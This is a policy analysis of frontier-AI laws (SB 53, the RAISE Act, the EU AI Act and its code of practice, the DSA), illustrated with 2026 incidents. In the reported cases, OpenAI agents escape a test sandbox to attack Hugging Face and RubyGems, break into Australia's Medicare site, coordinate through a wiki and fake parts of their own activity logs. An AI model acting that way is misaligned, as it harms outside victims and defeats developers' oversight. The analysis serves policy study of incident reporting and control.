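In the Hugging Face incident, the risk assessment itself caused the harm. Developers therefore need to ask, before running a capable model, what it could reach if the isolation failed and who would notice. The Medicare case suggests that they should ask this about ordinary tasks too, because an agent that was only looking up spending figures also broke into a computer system.

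The duties that companies owe one another along the value chain would not have helped here. Services Australia was affected because it had a website, not because it had built something on OpenAI's models. It depended on OpenAI to search its own logs, recognise what had happened and decide to email the agency. Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, but few organisations have as much technical skill.

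A deadline for warning victims would help, but it would remove only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to warn Services Australia within three days of recording the Medicare incident, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent while it was running.

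Strict penalties could also make companies less willing to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing old runs, and a company that expects a lawsuit over whatever it finds has a reason to skip the review. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring monitoring and review, and by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents. They would still need someone outside the company to check the logs, because a developer that never looked could also report that it had found no incidents.

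## California and New York: duties set by revenue and computing power

California law already required developers to report serious AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it didn't apply to this one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

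California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, and an analysis by the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

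### Two tiers of developer

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text Newsom signed, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

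| | Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | (no duty) | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part |
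| Internal use of models | (no duty) | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Not mislead people about catastrophic risk | Not mislead people about whether it follows its framework |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | (same duty) |
| Employees | Not silence or punish safety staff who report a danger | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

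The developer must have used that much computing power itself, so the law would not cover the start-up that fine-tuned a model into a health chatbot. Revenue from any line of business counts, so Google would qualify on its advertising revenue alone. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a developer that grew from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028.

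A framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risk from models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to write on each. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

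### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
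- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere don't count, unless the other source is also an AI model.

These numbers are much lower than those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the harm must come from a "single incident". A chatbot flaw that seriously harmed 52,000 users a year, one at a time, would not be a catastrophic risk, and neither would the twenty extra ransom attacks in the earlier example, at $5 million each. Even a billion-dollar ransom attack might fall outside the definition if a gang directed the model throughout, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only what a model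 does without meaningful human oversight.

This fits oddly with the revenue threshold, because size matters most for common harms, which SB 53 mostly leaves to other laws. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover.

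### Fifteen days to report an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. Someone is hurt because a thief stole or altered a model or because the developer lost control of it, or a catastrophic risk results in harm. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

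The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion is worded too narrowly to cover that test, which OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. METR published this finding 16 days after Snow testified. OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives no method for measuring such an increase.

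The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant companies to report every security incident under SB 53. That is reasonable in general, but the reporting rule seems of little use if about 700 agents can attack another company without triggering it. The break-in at Australia's Medicare site would not have triggered it either. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to California but not to warn Services Australia.

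### Employees who report a danger

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored its own framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, but not reports to journalists.

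If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A large developer must also give the employee monthly updates through its anonymous channel and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

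These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still lets any employee report a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law has much weaker protection, and such employees may be the first to notice a problem. In OpenAI's case, the security team was brought in because an internal service failed on 4 July.

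### Thirteen minutes of revenue

A large developer that fails to follow its framework, fails to file a required report or makes a misleading statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum penalty equals about 13 minutes of its revenue, or about one minute of Alphabet's. Even a company just above the $500 million threshold would lose only 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a month's delay reduced OpenAI's sales for that month by 5%, the company would lose more than it would by paying 160 maximum fines. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a long breach as one violation or many.

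The penalty section applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

A finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules may deter the company more than a fine, because it would interest business customers, investors and anyone suing OpenAI. But SB 53 does not provide for court orders to change a company's practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking such an order, among other things, in the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November under older laws.

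### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

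OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model.

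Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI chose a convenient time to settle their meaning, since the stricter reading might have delayed the model it was releasing. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the question earlier.

The two sides also disagree about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is decent evidence against OpenAI's conclusion, though a model can rank first and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy the framework was meant to cover.

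The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the dispute went to court, a judge would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse breaking the framework on those grounds. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might therefore excuse what it wrote in the system card but not the release itself.

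### Binding promises, unchecked facts

The complaint is good evidence for the main defence of SB 53, that it makes published promises enforceable. The largest developers had published frameworks before the law required them to, as the legislature acknowledged, but a company that broke its framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now a small watchdog that finds a possible contradiction between a framework and a system card can ask the attorney general to act.

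However, each company decides how firm its promise is. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarized the law's requirement to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

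Critics also object that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". According to the California State Assembly, a July 2025 draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before Newsom signed the bill.

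The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why that matters. Anyone could read the framework and the system card, but only OpenAI had the full evidence on how autonomous the model was. Without that evidence, outsiders have little chance of catching errors in a company's documents unless the documents contradict each other.

Outside investigators depend on the company's consent. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to examining 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded.

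*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026), makes a more ambitious case for the law. It argues that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use and having government bodies verify the companies' claims. One co-author has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the group is well informed but not entirely detached.

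The law's first year produced little that the public can use, although the argument for gathering evidence first is sensible. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for developers' incident reports and internal-risk summaries. The public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027 and will go to the legislature and the governor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". SB 53 also assigns officials to review reports but gives them no power to inspect developers. If they doubt a report, they have to rely on the attorney general's ordinary powers, such as subpoenas.

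California took a step towards outside checks on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. The laws are useful preparation for outside audits, but they do not oblige OpenAI or Google to hire an auditor.

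OpenAI supported both laws. Fortune (2026) reported that in August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. An expert told Fortune that OpenAI might partly be trying to prevent a disaster, but that tougher rules could also hold back its competitors. Both could be true, but lawmakers can't use either to judge whether a particular amendment is good.

### New York's version

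New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would rewrite it. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 bring it close to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Both laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside New York's rule too. The laws differ mostly in speed and supervision, as the amended text from the New York State Senate shows.

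| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
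| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act |

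If the Medicare break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August under New York's shorter deadline and 27 August under California's. New York's deadline also runs from when a developer knows enough to suspect an incident, so the developer has less room to delay reporting by calling its investigation unfinished.

The new office may matter more than the deadline. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, and developers must pay its costs. Large developers can't legally operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners and contact people, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. SB 53 doesn't provide for such a list. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year, or less than five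 minutes of OpenAI's revenue) on top of any others.

The office will sit in the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers, so it could borrow staff who are used to questioning large companies. But the act does not expressly let it inspect a developer or order an audit, and it cannot block a model's release merely because the model is dangerous. How much it achieves will depend on its rules and whom it hires.

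### Attempts to replace the state laws

Developers and many federal politicians would prefer one national rule. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

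Congress has considered several draft federal laws, including one that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026 to require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that their draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

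A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither California nor New York has a power like that. Someone who wants stricter oversight could reasonably accept the override of state laws in the Senate draft but not in the House bill, depending on how each defines the duties and who enforces them.

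The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, and in November Ziosi described SB 53 as a law California was still implementing. Other states are following California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Because the duties are nearly identical in several states, a developer can mostly write one framework and publish it everywhere, which weakens the complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules.

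SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict. New York allows the same, but developers that do so must send its office a copy of every report.

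## The EU AI Act: duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act empowers the European Commission to test a model and to stop its release. Officials in California and New York can read what a developer sends them, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give them either of those powers. The EU Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Its strictest duties cover only models with systemic risk, and the Commission's AI Office enforces those duties.

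### How a model enters the stricter tier

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain. These risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because the models could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

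This definition is hard to apply to a new model with confidence, so lawmakers added a compute threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

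California's upper tier covers only the giant among the four invented firms compared earlier, while the EU threshold also covers the open-weight lab and the frontier start-up. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption ends when a model has systemic risk. The start-up therefore has the same duties as Google. Appenzeller and Perault warn about this kind of burden, but a law with a revenue test would not have covered a model only four months behind the best.

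The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, much as bank supervisors can add a bank that scores below their cutoff. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and approves alerts by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most of the criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training data and benchmark results, but two measure its reach by counting registered end users and registered business users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

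The largest developers can easily pass the threshold of 10,000 European business customers. OpenAI has 2.5 million business customers worldwide, so it would pass if one in 250 were European. But reach is only one of the criteria, and passing the threshold doesn't automatically put a model in the stricter tier. The count is also a poor measure of reach for open-weight models, because people can download and run them without registering.

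A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue in that notice that its model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. For example, a company that used an inefficient training method might show that its model is far less capable than others of the same size. The argument has to rest on the model's characteristics, so a good safety team would probably not be enough. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

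A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

### The four duties in Article 55

The provider must first evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.

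The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, and threats to fundamental rights. This range is wider than California's, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The chatbot flaw that harmed 52,000 users a year might therefore count. The provider could reply that the flaw was unrelated to high-impact capabilities, since a much weaker chatbot could have had it too.

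The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days.

Finally, the provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks. The 2026 incidents showed that developers also have to contain their own agents, although lawmakers were thinking mainly of thieves breaking in.

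These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Until that deadline, a company may have to do more for a new model than for an older one that more people use.

### How the code of practice turns duties into steps

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission asked independent experts to draft a code that would fill in the details, and published it in July 2025 as the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, later led the Carnegie report in favour of California's law.

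A company that signs the chapter writes a safety framework and sets out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, and estimates how likely and severe they are. It then adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with its criteria. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, explains that the company sends the AI Office a Model Report describing all this before putting the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company must update the report as risks change, assign responsibility for oversight and protect whistleblowers.

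These steps are close to those in the companies' own frameworks, and each company still chooses its own limit. The main difference is that the AI Office sees the result. In the ransom example, the public could not find out whether the company's estimate for its safeguards was 90% or 70%, but the AI Office would receive the analysis behind that estimate and could ask for the rest of the evidence.

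The code also requires companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to their own tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this rule as an answer to the complaint that developers assess their own models. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

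The second exception is hard to avoid while so few people can test a model for dangerous biology or hacking skills. But the company runs the search and judges who is qualified, possibly just before a product launch, so the AI Office will have to look closely at any failed search.

The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents. Each deadline runs from the day the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

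| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The second row matters most here, because California's law has no equivalent. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could qualify under that row without causing any injury or billion-dollar loss. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a European health agency instead of Australia's Medicare site, and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day deadline would have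 been 17 August, counting from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. A report under the code goes to regulators, though, so the hacked agency would still have had to hear from them or from OpenAI separately.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

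A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, it must follow a European harmonised standard, once one exists, or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information than a signatory. Meta could therefore use a different method of risk assessment, perhaps a better one, but it would have to persuade officials who already use the code as their reference point that the method is adequate.

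Signing the code doesn't prove compliance either. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before the enforcement powers began, argues that the Office's first months of enforcement will help determine whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a gesture.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and it can fine a company just for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

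The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the terms. Officials can ask for the model's weights (its trained internal numbers), its source code, the servers that host it and any access that the company's own employees have. They can make the company stop logging their activity, so that it can't learn which tests to prepare for. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These powers give far more access than METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI agreed to.

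If officials find a problem, they can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. They normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can make legally binding. A company could not drop a binding commitment by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a new model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act. This power would therefore be harder to use against a dangerous model from a company that had followed every rule.

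The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above 500 million euros and equals about 11 days of their revenue. At OpenAI's third-quarter pace of $40 billion a year, that would be $1.2 billion, while SB 53's maximum for one violation equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The actual EU limit would be lower, because it is based on turnover in the previous financial year and OpenAI is growing fast. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

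The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. In late July, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and was already recruiting when the powers began. The European Commission (2026) plans to set up a separate European capacity for evaluating models, but doesn't expect it to operate until 2027. Until then, the Office will have to choose its cases carefully or rely on outside experts.

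### The first requests and the warning of 11 September

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is probably the most reliable of the reported dates, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received a request. Other accounts use 29 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests, or 1 September, when the Commission did so at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

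The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen writes that the requests went mainly to companies not already talking to the Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Starting with the companies that had told the Office least was reasonable, but it meant that the developers behind that summer's incidents may have faced no formal questions at first.

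The Office also opened three channels for outside reports. Anyone can use the first to complain about providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises. The second is a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider, and it is open to more employees than California's protections for safety staff. The third is for companies that build on someone else's model and believe that its provider has broken the Act. The start-up behind the health chatbot could use it if its supplier refused to provide the required documentation. A company attacked by a stray agent, as Hugging Face was, has no dedicated channel and would have to try the general complaint tool.

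When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but providers can grant such access voluntarily, and it need not lead to enforcement.

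In October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the Office had asked providers of the most advanced models about their security, including whether they test models in environments the models can't break out of. In a speech five days later, she also mentioned questions about outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had found insufficient.

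A request for information is an early step. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or fines under these rules.

### Did Europe learn of an incident from a blog post?

Brando Benifei helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as rapporteur. After the Hugging Face attack, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

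A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, Benifei was wrong about the Commission, though other Europeans may well have learned from the blog. But OpenAI's private warning can't have come much before its public one, because by its own account it connected the attack to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

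The code would not have forced OpenAI to report sooner. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it had five days, until 25 July, to report it. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the attack, when no reporting deadline applied. The duties to assess risks and maintain security are more relevant to that period, because the AI Office could ask why nobody was monitoring the tests.

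Benifei's complaint fits two later cases better. OpenAI did file an incident report about the wiki its agents had used as a message board. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, two days after OpenAI's public admission, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, so the date would help show whether the company had reported without undue delay.

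On 11 September, researchers outside OpenAI and the Commission revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on the attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and whether OpenAI broke the law also depends on when it found out about the attack.

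A larger legal problem is that many of these incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A legal analysis on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this exclusion a structural gap, because lawmakers tied the duties to when a model goes on the market.

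Other parts of the Act suggest that it can apply before a model is released. Article 55 expressly covers risks that come from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is finished. Both provisions would achieve little if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. A weaker argument is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, so it is a poor fit for an accidental escape.

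*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reportedly took part in the attack alongside the unreleased one, and a company can hardly claim a research exemption for a model it already sells. That argument would not apply to an attack involving only unreleased models.

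The Commission could still ask how a developer contains its experiments, since it has authority over the developer's commercial models, but it could not recall a model that was never on the market. Lawmakers could settle the matter by making the duties start when a company begins a large training run or first lets its staff use the model.

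## The EU Digital Services Act: duties set by number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on the number of users, rather than mainly on the model as the AI Act does. Lawmakers adopted it in 2022 with social networks, online shops and search engines in mind. It comes closest to reflecting the argument that a flaw matters more when a billion people use the product. Large platforms have filed risk assessments under it since 2023, so there is already some evidence of what a duty to assess risk achieves.

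### What 45 million users trigger

The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine above that threshold as "very large" under Article 33, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). It designates individual services rather than companies, so Google Search, YouTube and Google Maps count separately. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* puts the total at 28 services.

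The company behind a very large service must assess its systemic risks every year. Hacker and colleagues point out that the law never defines systemic risk but lists four kinds: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and security; and harm to people's health and well-being, including children's. The company must consider how the service's design, such as the algorithm that chooses what people see, adds to each risk. The chatbot flaw that harmed 52,000 users a year could easily count as a systemic risk, because the harm doesn't have to come from one incident or from an advanced capability.

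Before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks, the company must assess that feature separately. It must also take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, though the law sets no numerical limit on the risk that remains.

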